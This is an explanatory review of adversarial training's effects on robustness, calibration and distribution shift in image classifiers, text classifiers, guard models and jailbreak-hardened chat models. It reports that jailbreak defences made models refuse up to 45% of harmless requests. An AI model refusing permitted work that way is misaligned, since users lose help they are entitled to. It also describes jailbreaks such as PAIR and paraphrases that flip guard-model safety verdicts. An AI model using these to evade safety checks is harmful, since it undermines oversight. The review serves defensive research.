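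Researchers can already measure reliance on spurious features in ImageNet classifiers without cutting and pasting images. For *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected photographs that contain a spurious feature but not the object that usually goes with it. For example, bird feeders are clearly visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird images, and classifiers predict "hummingbird" for photographs of feeders with no hummingbird in them. Neuhaus and colleagues identified 322 spurious features across 233 classes. Because they used an adversarially robust network to find them, a comparison based on these features might be biased against such networks. Standard networks shared most of the features, but a fair test should also include features found by examining standard models.

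The hospital team could run a simpler check by covering the marker on its test scans and measuring how much accuracy each classifier loses. If the hardened classifier loses more, the team could try a method that targets the marker directly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes one in which a second network is trained to identify the hospital from the classifier's internal features, while the classifier is trained to produce features that make the second network fail. The survey also calls this method "adversarial training", but it involves no worst-case changes to the images and isn't designed to defend against them.

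## Does adversarial training have the same effects in language models?

Adversarial training has inconsistent effects on language models. Text classifiers have become more or less accurate on text from new sources, depending on the attack used in training. The few available calibration measurements show overconfidence or no clear change, whereas adversarially trained image models are typically underconfident. Training chat models against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests) makes them refuse more harmless requests, but refusal rates don't measure calibration. Most of the classifier results date from 2020 to 2022 and come from BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than today's chat models.

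### What an attacker can change in a text

An attacker can't brighten a word by 8/255. One alternative is to replace words, which turns the search for the worst change into a combinatorial problem. If each of N words has M possible substitutes, there are (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions of the text. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has about 3.7 quadrillion. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, use a cheap search called A2T:

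1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Words with larger gradients matter more.
2. Starting with the most important word, try substitutes that lie close to it in a separate set of embeddings, designed to place synonyms near each other.
3. Discard any substitute that changes the part of speech, or that makes the new text too different from the original according to a small neural network.

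The other approach is to shift the embeddings. They are continuous, so projected gradient descent works much as it does on images, but the shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to real words.

These attacks have no common unit for the perturbation budget. A word-substitution attack may limit the number of replaced words or require a minimum similarity score, while an embedding attack limits a distance whose meaning depends on the scale of the model's embeddings. Keeping the budget small is also a less reliable way to preserve the correct label in text than in images. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after every pixel is changed by 8/255, but changing one word of "the plot is good" can make a positive review negative.

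### Accuracy on text from another source

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on three sets of reviews (IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp) and on SNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested each model on a different dataset for the same task. Besides A2T, they used a variant, A2T-MLM, in which a language model proposes substitutes that fit the surrounding text. The table shows how each kind of adversarial training changed accuracy on the new dataset, in percentage points:

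| Trained on → tested on | BERT, A2T | BERT, A2T-MLM | RoBERTa, A2T | RoBERTa, A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → Yelp | +0.37 | −1.46 | +0.32 | +0.39 |
| Rotten Tomatoes → Yelp | −2.15 | −5.28 | +0.03 | −0.49 |
| Yelp → IMDB | +0.93 | −3.30 | −0.08 | −1.50 |
| SNLI → MNLI | +0.45 | −2.41 | +0.22 | −2.84 |

With A2T, accuracy on the new data rose in six of the eight cases. But the gains were small and one large loss nearly cancelled them, so the average change was 0.01 points. With A2T-MLM, accuracy on the new data fell in seven cases and by 2.1 points on average, compared with an average drop of 1.3 points on the original test data.

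Yoo and Qi suggest that A2T-MLM often changes the meaning of a text. The language model generates replacement words that are likely in context, and "bad" is as likely as "good" in many reviews. When "bad" replaces "good" in a positive review, the training data contain a negative review labelled as positive. This would explain why two attacks with the same constraints had such different effects.

A2T also compared well with ordinary data augmentation. Two augmentation methods, one of which translates text into German and back, each raised accuracy on the new dataset in only two of the eight cases. On corrupted images, however, augmentation usually beat adversarial training. Yoo and Qi kept all the clean examples and attacked only about 20% of the training set in each pass, so their results may not hold for training entirely on attacked text.

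#### Words or embeddings?

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared attacks on words with attacks on embeddings. They trained BERT on IMDB or Rotten Tomatoes and tested it on Yelp. They also measured how often four word-substitution attacks succeeded on the original test data. The last two columns average over these attacks, and lower values are better:

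| Training | Yelp accuracy, trained on IMDB | Yelp accuracy, trained on Rotten Tomatoes | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.24% | 87.06% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| A2T (words) | 89.97% | 83.62% | 59.5% | 56.1% |
| A2T-MLM (words) | 89.15% | 81.79% | 49.2% | 57.2% |
| PGD (embeddings) | 92.11% | 88.16% | 66.2% | 60.5% |
| LDS (embeddings) | 92.09% | 81.80% | 71.4% | 61.5% |
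| Back-translation (no attack) | 91.50% | 87.77% | 41.6% | 56.5% |

Training with PGD attacks on the embeddings raised accuracy on Yelp by about one point in both cases, but it gave almost no protection against word substitution, and attacks on the IMDB model succeeded slightly more often than without it. Attacking words during training gave more protection but lowered accuracy on Yelp. The PGD attack could move the embeddings by only 0.003 in ℓ2 distance, so it may have acted mainly as a mild regulariser, which discourages overfitting. That would resemble the CIFAR-10 results, in which attack budgets too small to provide security gave the best accuracy on corrupted images.

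LDS penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and shifted embeddings. It raised accuracy on Yelp by 0.9 points when the model was trained on IMDB but lowered it by 5.3 points when the model was trained on Rotten Tomatoes, so the result from one training set does not generalise to the other.

The two groups also disagree about A2T. For BERT trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, Yoo and Qi found a gain of 0.4 points, whereas Altinisik and colleagues found a loss of 1.3. Their standard BERT models differ even more. After training on Rotten Tomatoes, one scored 90.6% on Yelp and the other 87.1%. This 3.5-point gap is larger than most effects that either group attributes to adversarial training, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence of benefit or harm.

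### Calibration of text classifiers

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured the calibration of BERT with several training methods. One was virtual adversarial training (VAT), a close relative of adversarial training. It looks for the small shift of the embeddings that most changes the model's output, whatever the correct label is, and penalises that change. They used three text collections (newsgroup posts, scientific abstracts and questions from Yahoo Answers), each with all its categories and with some left out. The table shows ECE on ordinary test data:

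| Method | Newsgroups, 15 categories | Newsgroups, all 20 | Science, 100 categories | Science, all 134 | Yahoo, 8 categories | Yahoo, all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 9.24% | 11.61% | 6.81% | 6.74% | 10.11% | 10.54% |
| VAT | 9.07% | 11.28% | 7.27% | 6.76% | 10.96% | 7.92% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.42% | 8.17% | 3.63% | 4.43% | 5.18% | 4.24% |
| Kong and colleagues' method | 3.69% | 4.43% | 3.24% | 3.04% | 3.03% | 3.42% |

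VAT lowered ECE in three cases and raised it in the other three. Most changes were below half a point. The largest improvement was on the full Yahoo data, but VAT raised ECE when two of the ten categories were left out. The comparison also favoured VAT, because Kong and colleagues chose its perturbation size to minimise ECE on held-out data. Temperature scaling lowered ECE in all six cases.

Kong and colleagues' own method uses an adversary for a different purpose. It moves some training examples relatively far in the direction that most raises the loss, then trains the model to be as unsure as possible about them. The image method CCAT similarly trains the model to be less confident on attacked inputs instead of training it to give the correct label. Kong and colleagues' method also blends pairs of examples and their labels. On the newsgroup data, the adversarial part alone lowered ECE from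 11.61% to 7.98%, while blending alone lowered it to 4.43%. They found that moving the adversarial examples too short a distance made the model underconfident, because the examples still resembled real text.

#### Text that belongs to no category

Kong and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" in their title to refer to detecting text that belongs to none of a classifier's categories, not to calibration under distribution shift. For example, they gave a newsgroup classifier sentences from film reviews. No prediction can be right on such text, so comparing confidence with accuracy isn't informative. They instead measured how well low confidence identified this text, averaging detection scores over a range of confidence thresholds.

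By this measure, VAT did better than standard training in five of six cases. On film reviews, VAT raised the score from 21.65 to 29.62 (higher is better). But when the unfamiliar text came from left-out categories of the same collection, the score changed by between −0.9 and +0.3. VAT therefore helped with text from an obviously different source but made little difference with text that resembled the training data.

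### Overconfidence that looks like robustness

Poor calibration can also distort measurements of robustness. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) show in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that a text classifier with extreme confidence can appear up to three times as robust as it is.

Many attacks on text replace one word at a time and keep the changes that lower the model's confidence in the correct class. Suppose a classifier with two classes has logits that differ by 4, which gives a confidence of 0.982. Replacing one word reduces the difference to 3 and the confidence to 0.953, so the attacker learns that this word matters. If the logits are all multiplied by 20, the differences become 80 and 60, and a computer rounds both confidences to exactly 1. The attacker can no longer tell which replacements help, although the same replacements would still fool the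 model.

Raina and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, another model of the BERT family, on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. To remove the illusion, they fitted a temperature on held-out data, ran the attack on the rescaled model and then tried the altered texts on the original model. The table shows results for a common word-substitution attack called TextFooler:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean confidence on clean text | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy when the attack uses the recalibrated model |
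|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 97.1% | 17.8% | |
| Standard, with logits scaled up | 89.0% | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PGD on embeddings | 88.2% | 97.6% | 19.9% | |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 88.6% | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

The second row is the clearest demonstration because scaling up the logits doesn't change any predictions. DDi-AT is an adversarial training method that had shown promising results on images. Raina and colleagues traced its extreme confidence to the step that normalises the gradients during training. Adding this step to standard training, without an adversary, also raised accuracy under attack to 47.2%, but recalibration reduced it to 18.8%.

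Some of the benefit of adversarial training was real. Under PWWS, a different word-substitution attack, the model trained using PGD with gradient normalisation scored 64.5% before recalibration and 25.2% after it, which was still higher than the standard model's 20.4%.

Extreme underconfidence can also mislead an attacker. When Raina and colleagues lowered the standard model's confidence to just above 50% on every text, its accuracy under a character-level attack rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Fitting a temperature in the usual way barely changed that accuracy, but searching directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best reduced it to 22.0%. To choose between two classifiers of written medical reports, the hospital team should therefore check calibration first, then attack recalibrated copies of both.

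#### Overconfident after adversarial training

In the same measurements, the standard model's mean confidence was 8.1 percentage points above its accuracy. After ordinary adversarial training, the gap was 9.3 points with PGD on embeddings and 9.7 with ASCC, which limits the shifts to combinations of synonyms. All three models were therefore poorly calibrated. Unlike most robust image models, the two adversarially trained models were overconfident, slightly more so than the standard model.

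Attack size may explain the difference from image models, since tiny shifts of the embeddings may barely increase the overlap between classes. Image models trained with very small attack budgets also stayed overconfident. This explanation is tentative because the budgets cannot be compared directly and these confidence figures come from one dataset and one network.

### Guard models and paraphrases

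More recent work has measured calibration in guard models, which check whether a chat model's responses are safe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found that harmless rewording of a response could change a guard model's verdict. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41.

To reduce this sensitivity, Pinneri and Louizos used a language model to paraphrase each response, and trained the guard model to give every version the same score. With scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$ for the n versions and a shared target $\hat p$, the loss is

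$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i-\hat p\right|$$

The target is a percentile of the guard model's own scores for the paraphrases. When a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, it is the 25th percentile, so that these outliers don't pull the target towards "safe". It is the 75th percentile when a few score much lower, and the 40th when the scores are roughly symmetric.

Across six open guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, this training cut ECE by up to 40%, although it was not designed to improve calibration. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a safety benchmark, rose for five of the six models.

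Pinneri and Louizos's method uses whatever paraphrases the language model produces, without labels, and they describe it as protection against natural variation, not attacks. Adversarial training would instead search for the paraphrase that most increases the model's error and train on it with the correct label. The improvement in ECE therefore doesn't show that worst-case training would also improve calibration.

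Consistency doesn't guarantee good calibration. A guard model that gave every response a score of 0.9 would be perfectly consistent but useless. Similarly, when Pinneri and Louizos used the mean score as the target, the models' verdicts changed less often, but partly because the models rated more responses as safe, and accuracy fell.

The effect on new styles of writing was mixed. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the responses in styles absent from training, such as legal prose and pirate talk. In all six models, training reduced the share of confident "unsafe" ratings that at least one paraphrase changed. The share of confident "safe" ratings changed this way rose in three models and fell in the other three.

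Pinneri and Louizos also report a connection in the other direction, with temperature scaling making verdicts more consistent. For ShieldGemma, one of the guard models, the share of ambiguous responses with a changed verdict fell from 50% to 3%. But they count a response as ambiguous if its original score is between 0.25 and 0.75, and temperature scaling changes which responses fall into this range. It can't move a score across 0.5, as they acknowledge, so it can't change any verdict. The total number of inconsistent verdicts must have stayed the same, so the drop is weak evidence that better calibration makes judgements more consistent.

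### Training against jailbreaks

For chat models, the main documented side effect of adversarial training is that they refuse more harmless requests. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, compared several defences on Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Some of these defences attack the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while reading a request. In Yi and colleagues' own method, LATPC, the attack works as follows:

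1. Compute the average difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests.
2. Keep only the components of this difference that vary least from one pair of requests to another.
3. Subtract a multiple of these components from the hidden state of a harmful request, so that it looks more like a harmless one.
4. Train the model to refuse the request anyway.

The attack uses a direction computed from averages instead of searching for the worst change to each request, so training against it is adversarial training only in a looser sense than PGD training on images.

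The table shows the success rate of PAIR, a jailbreak method that uses another language model to rewrite harmful requests, along with results on two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and TriviaQA. The last column is the share of 130 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused:

| Defence | PAIR success | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
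| None | 62.4% | 62.6% | 52.4 | 10.0% |
| RT (safety fine-tuning without an adversary) | 40.3% | 62.9% | 59.9 | 18.6% |
| LAT | 39.0% | 63.0% | 51.1 | 37.2% |
| Targeted-LAT | 11.3% | 62.2% | 51.6 | 44.6% |
| ReFAT | 23.9% | 62.4% | 52.7 | 29.2% |
| LATPC | 17.0% | 63.1% | 60.0 | 26.2% |

The four adversarial methods raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 10% to between 26% and 45%, but barely lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

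LATPC may have refused more harmless requests than the table suggests. Another table in the same paper gives a higher refusal rate on Llama3-8B, 36.2%, and the improvement that Yi and colleagues calculate there matches that figure. If 36.2% is right, LATPC refused more harmless requests than ReFAT did.

The increase in excessive refusals depends on the model. With LATPC, the refusal rate rose from 22.5% to 45.0% on Mistral-7B and from 13.1% to 33.1% on Gemma-7B, but only from 28.5% to 29.7% on Qwen2-7B. The defence was also weak on Qwen2-7B, where PAIR still succeeded 73.6% of the time. Adversarial training isn't the only cause of excessive refusals. On Mistral-7B, RT raised the rate to 49.2%, more than LATPC did.

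#### Why harmless requests get refused

Yi and colleagues found that harmless requests that look suspicious had hidden states close to those of other harmless requests before training, but between those of harmless and harmful requests afterwards. A variation on the earlier Gaussian example suggests why this kind of training leads to refusals. In the original example, the adversary attacked both classes equally, so the boundary between them stayed in place, but in training against jailbreaks it attacks only the harmful class.

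Suppose harmful requests have a mean of +1 and harmless ones a mean of −1, both with a variance of 1. During training, an attack lowers the mean of the harmful requests to 0.5 and leaves the harmless ones unchanged. The best boundary then shifts from 0 to −0.25, halfway between the new means, and the model refuses 23% of harmless requests instead of 16%. Temperature scaling can't undo this, because it doesn't move the boundary.

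Yi and colleagues' remedy does act on the boundary. When a simple classifier recognises a request as only seemingly harmful, their method, LATPC, shifts the request's hidden state towards those of harmless requests. Without this step, LATPC refused 52.3% of the harmless requests on Llama3-8B and 83.1% on Mistral-7B. They call the step "post-aware calibration", but it isn't designed to match the model's confidence to its accuracy.

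#### Refusals, usefulness and calibration

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer, not how confident it is when it answers or how often those answers are right. A model could refuse nearly half of all harmless requests and still be perfectly calibrated on the rest.

Accuracy on MMLU doesn't measure calibration either, because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but researchers could measure calibration with little extra work. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and Yi and colleagues already score each option by its likelihood under the model. Researchers could convert these scores into probabilities for the options to get a confidence for every question, then compute ECE before and after adversarial training. Repeating this on questions from other sources would show whether any change in calibration also holds under distribution shift.

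## Why do results from one dataset fail to carry over to others?

Adversarial training uses a fixed perturbation budget, but datasets differ in image size, in the distance between their classes and in how strongly misleading features predict the label. The same budget can be mild on one dataset and severe on another. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, pushing pixel values towards their extremes without changing the objects shown raised the accuracy of adversarially trained models under attack from 43% to 79%. Studies of different datasets also tend to differ in network, training data and budget, so some apparent dataset effects have other causes.

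### One budget on different image sizes

When an attacker changes every pixel value by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change grows with the square root of the number d of pixel values:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and a 224 × 224 one, the usual size for ImageNet models, has 150,528. The table converts some common budgets:

| Budget | 32 × 32 image | 224 × 224 image |
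|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, as an ℓ2 length | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, as an ℓ2 length | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, as an ℓ2 length | 1.74 | 12.17 |
| ℓ2 budget of 0.5, as an equal change to every pixel value | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |

RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet (4/255) is half its budget for CIFAR-10 (8/255), but allows a change with 3.5 times the ℓ2 length.

ℓ∞ budgets give a fairer comparison across image sizes than ℓ2 budgets. A CIFAR-10 image can be enlarged to 224 × 224 by turning each pixel into a 7 × 7 block. Enlarging an attack in the same way leaves its ℓ∞ size unchanged but makes its ℓ2 length seven times as large. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to 3.5 on the larger image, and the ℓ2 budget of 5 that greatly increased an ImageNet model's reliance on backgrounds corresponds to only about 0.7 on CIFAR-10. A developer who used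 the best ℓ2 budget for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 0.1, at 224 × 224 would be training at a seventh of the intended strength.

In this example the ℓ∞ budget carries over exactly, but a real high-resolution photograph also contains fine detail that the small image lacks, which gives an attacker more to work with. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, describe an extreme case in which every pixel value is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If the label depends on whether one particular value exceeds ½, an attack succeeds on a share 2ε of the images, whatever their size. If it depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds ½, the attacker can push them all in the same direction, and the share is at least

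$$1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

which approaches 1 as the images get larger. For ε = 1/255, a normal approximation puts the share at about 55% for 32 × 32 images and almost 100% for 224 × 224 images, compared with 0.8% for the one-pixel rule. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar, not independent, so extra resolution should help an attacker much less than this.

### Changing the images but not the task

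Ding and colleagues' main experiment is the most direct evidence that a dataset can alter what adversarial training does. They changed the images of CIFAR-10 while keeping the labels, and trained new models on each version. To each pixel value x between 0 and 1 they applied

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac12$$

At p = 2 nothing changes. A larger p, which they call the saturation level, pushes each value towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. A value of 0.6, for example, becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16. They used the same network and the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 throughout, and tested each model on the version of the data it had trained on:

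| Saturation level p | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 16.3 points | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 9.6 points | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 13.4 points | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 12.9 points | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 13.0 points | 79.4% |
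| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 10.1 points | 79.3% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 points | 79.7% |

From p = 2 to p = 16, the standard model's accuracy fell by only two points, while the adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack almost doubled. Above p = 16, the standard model's accuracy drops further because the images lose information.

In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training also varied between versions of the dataset, from 16.3 points to almost nothing. A researcher who had only the p = ∞ version would conclude that adversarial training doesn't reduce clean accuracy. The study didn't measure calibration or robustness to distribution shift, but models with lower clean accuracy usually do worse on shifted images too.

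The p = ∞ version is easy to defend because every pixel value is 0 or 1, and a change of 8/255 can't move a value past the midpoint. A classifier that rounds each value therefore removes the attack completely. The adversarially trained models had a clean accuracy of about 80% at every level from p = 4 upwards, the same as standard training achieved on fully rounded images. These models may have learned to round the values even when the values in between still carried useful information.

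Results on MNIST fit this explanation. Ding and colleagues blurred the handwritten digits slightly, adding grey pixels around the strokes. Models with standard training scored between 98.5% and 99.3% on every version of the digits. Under attack, adversarially trained models scored 98.1% on pure black-and-white digits, 95.1% on the original ones and 83.1% on the most blurred.

One dataset can also be harder than another for standard training but easier for adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 81.2%. After an algorithm reduced the same images to outlines, standard training reached 88.3% and adversarial training reached 87.2%.

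Ding and colleagues' brightness test is the closest to a practical problem for the hospital team. They brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 images by raising each pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4. This had almost no effect on standard training, but the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained models both varied considerably. Two clinics with different exposure settings could therefore get different results from the same training recipe, even if each trained on its own scans.

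#### Is it the distance between classes?

In the earlier Gaussian example, with class means at ±μ, adversarial training multiplied the log-odds by 1 − ε/μ. With ε = 0.25, this factor is 0.75 for μ = 1 and 0.875 for μ = 2. Doubling the distance between the classes halves the proportional reduction in log-odds, so a given ε should do less harm when the classes are well separated.

Ding and colleagues found some support for this in real images. Versions of a dataset tended to have higher robust accuracy when their images were farther, in ℓ2 distance, from their nearest neighbours in other classes. But robust accuracy also differed between three versions of MNIST that had the same distance between classes, 7.12, after the contrast of two of them was lowered. It was 91.3% on blurred digits, 94.6% on the original digits and 98.6% on black-and-white digits. In the black-and-white version, lowering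 the contrast left the two pixel values 0.82 apart. An attacker with the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 can close at most 0.6 of that gap, so rounding still works. On blurred digits, some grey pixels are close enough to the midpoint for the attacker to push them across.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether saturated images are robust merely because a pixel value at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. Letting the attacker go beyond the valid range hardly changed the results, which rules this out. They reported no complete explanation.

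### More classes and less room to improve

An attacker has to reach only one wrong class, so attacks get easier as the number of classes grows. If an attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching each wrong class, independently of the others, it would succeed on 0.9% of images with 10 classes, 9% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. Real classes aren't independent, and most are irrelevant to a given image, so the number of similar classes probably matters more than the total. ImageNet has many similar classes, including two breeds of terrier that people struggle to tell apart.

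*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) compares a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, using real images. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the error rate was 23.9% for the standard network and 46.2% for the adversarially trained one, a difference of 22 points. On a subset of 200 classes, the rates were 7.9% and 25.1%, a difference of 17 points. With fewer classes, the harm looks smaller in points but larger as a ratio, since the error rate roughly tripled on 200 classes and only doubled on 1,000. The comparison between class counts is rough, because the researchers chose the 200 classes partly so that mistaking one for another would be an obvious error.

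The effect of adversarial training on calibration also depends on how overconfident the standard model was. Lowering mean confidence relative to accuracy narrows the gap between them only if the reduction is less than twice the initial overconfidence. With a reduction of 10 points, a model that starts out overconfident by 3 points ends up underconfident by 7, while one that starts out overconfident by 16 points ends up overconfident by only 6. These starting points are close to the ECE of Kireev and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 model on clean and corrupted images, so the same reduction would worsen calibration on the clean images and improve it on the corrupted ones.

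Accuracy has a similar limit. If a model with standard training already classifies 99% of a test set correctly, another method can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point but can lower it by much more.

### Stronger and weaker spurious features

The strength of a spurious correlation can determine whether adversarial training helps or harms, as the theory of feature separability and scale predicts. Datasets rarely include a measure of that strength, but researchers can control it by choosing which images to train on. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) does this with Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. When the correlation is strongest, all the training images with one label come from one source and all those with the other label come from another, so a model can learn to recognise the hospital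 instead of the disease.

The experiment compared ordinary supervised training with methods that first learn from images without labels. Supervised training became less accurate on new data as the shift grew more severe. In the most extreme version, the best results came from self-supervised training, which uses tasks such as matching two altered copies of an image. The best method can therefore depend on how a researcher samples a single dataset. The experiment did not include adversarial training, so how this change would affect it is unknown.

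### No method helps on every dataset

Methods other than adversarial training also give inconsistent results across datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues tested larger networks, self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of an image), pretraining on more data and several kinds of data augmentation, and none of these helped on every distribution shift.

DeepAugment, an augmentation method, distorts training images by passing them through another neural network with altered weights. It lowered a ResNet-50's error on the renditions in ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 57.8%. But when a model trained on photographs of North American shop fronts had to classify French ones, DeepAugment raised the error from 56.7% to 59.1%. The researchers suggest that existing augmentations mainly make models less dependent on texture, which doesn't help with unfamiliar architecture. Changing the camera instead of the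 country raised the standard network's error only from 27.2% to 28.6%. Similarly, a new scanner at a hospital may affect a model differently than new patients do.

Adversarial training mostly harmed accuracy on the datasets where Hendrycks and colleagues tested it, which did not include the shop fronts. Error rose from 58.7% to 71.6% on photographs with real blur and from 63.9% to 68.6% on ImageNet-R. In ImageNet-C, error fell on only two of the 15 corruptions, glass blur and pixelation.

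#### Nineteen methods on six datasets

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods, none of which was adversarial training. They created three kinds of shift in each of six datasets. The first breaks a spurious correlation. In the second, some values of a feature such as colour are rare in training, and in the third they are absent.

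Under spurious correlation, the most consistent method was training on images that a generative network had translated from one condition to another, such as one hospital's style to another's. When some values were rare, pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent. When some values were absent, pretraining also did best on the synthetic datasets, but not on Camelyon17 or iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs.

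Their results with colour show why such reversals happen. Randomly altering the colours of training images teaches a model to ignore colour. This was essential on two synthetic datasets, where colour was a distraction, but reduced accuracy on Camelyon17's cell images. Results also depended on which label the model had to predict. On dSprites, a set of simple coloured shapes, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not to unseen colours when the task was to name the shape. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

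Adversarial training also makes a model insensitive to input changes that are small in a chosen norm. By analogy, it should help when the shift resembles those changes and hurt when those changes carry information about the label. The gains on noisy CIFAR-10 images and the losses on foggy ones fit the first of these predictions.

#### Four relationships between ordinary and shifted accuracy

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned over 31,000 of them on new tasks. They then compared ordinary and shifted accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets and found four typical patterns:

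- Shifted accuracy rises steadily with ordinary accuracy.
- Networks with nearly equal ordinary accuracy, usually close to 100%, differ widely in shifted accuracy.
- Every network does very badly on the shifted data, however good its ordinary accuracy.
- The two accuracies show no clear relationship.

They never saw accuracy under shift fall systematically as clean accuracy rose. Adversarial training's loss of clean accuracy is therefore a good reason to expect a loss under shift on some datasets, but a poor one on others. Effective robustness has a meaningful baseline only on datasets where clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift.

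Wenzel and colleagues found that, averaged over all tasks, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on shifted data better than any other measure taken on the original data. Once they accounted for ordinary accuracy, accuracy under attack added almost nothing to the prediction. They didn't test adversarial training, so their results don't show what happens when a developer deliberately raises accuracy under attack.

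Calibration carried over worse than any other property measured. A network that was well calibrated on the original data was often poorly calibrated on the shifted data. The correlation between calibration and accuracy on the shifted data was strongly positive for one set of wildlife photographs and strongly negative for one set of satellite images. A study that used only one of these datasets could have reported that result as a general rule.

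### Differences that pass for dataset effects

Studies that use different datasets usually differ in other ways too, and some of these differences have effects as large as those attributed to adversarial training.

Network size is one example. Ding and colleagues trained three widths of the same architecture on the original CIFAR-10:

| Width factor | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy lost |
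|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.4% | 57.1% | 27.3 points |
| 1 | 92.5% | 78.4% | 14.1 points |
| 4 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 9.6 points |

If one group used the narrow network on one dataset and another group used the wide network on a second, readers could easily think the data caused the 18-point difference in how much adversarial training hurt performance.

Extra training data can have a similar effect. Among 16 pairs of vision transformers that Hesse and colleagues compared, those trained on a larger version of ImageNet had a relative accuracy of 0.69 on out-of-domain images, compared with 0.61 for the others. The 0.08 difference is more than twice the 0.03 they found between adversarial and standard training. The larger dataset made no difference to this score among convolutional networks, so subtracting the same amount from every model's score wouldn't correct for extra data.

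Training length affects calibration. Hesse and colleagues tested versions of one standard recipe that differ mainly in the number of passes through the data. The calibration error was 0.0048 after 100 passes, 0.0026 after 300 and 0.0030 after 600. The 0.0018 difference between the shortest and longest versions is larger than the 0.0012 difference associated with adversarial training in the same study.

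The effect of architecture is hard to isolate because different designs usually come with different pretraining. In Wenzel and colleagues' study, the average error on shifted data ranged from 36.4% for DeiT, a vision transformer, to 44.3% for DenseNet, an older convolutional network. They warn that the networks also differed in their pretraining procedures and sometimes in their pretraining data, and that fine-tuning them all in the same way doesn't remove the effect of these differences.

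Researchers can also bias the comparison by tuning the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 and reusing it on a second dataset, because adversarial training is then at its best strength on CIFAR-10 but at an arbitrary strength on the other. Kireev and colleagues chose a separate budget for each dataset, so their much smaller gain on ImageNet-100 is better evidence of a real dataset effect than a comparison between CIFAR-10 models and whichever ImageNet models are public.

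#### Public models with the same description

Even models with the same architecture, norm and budget can differ a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from a project to make adversarial training faster, and its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 53.8%. Taori and colleagues tested another ResNet-50 trained with the same ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and its clean accuracy was 62.4%.

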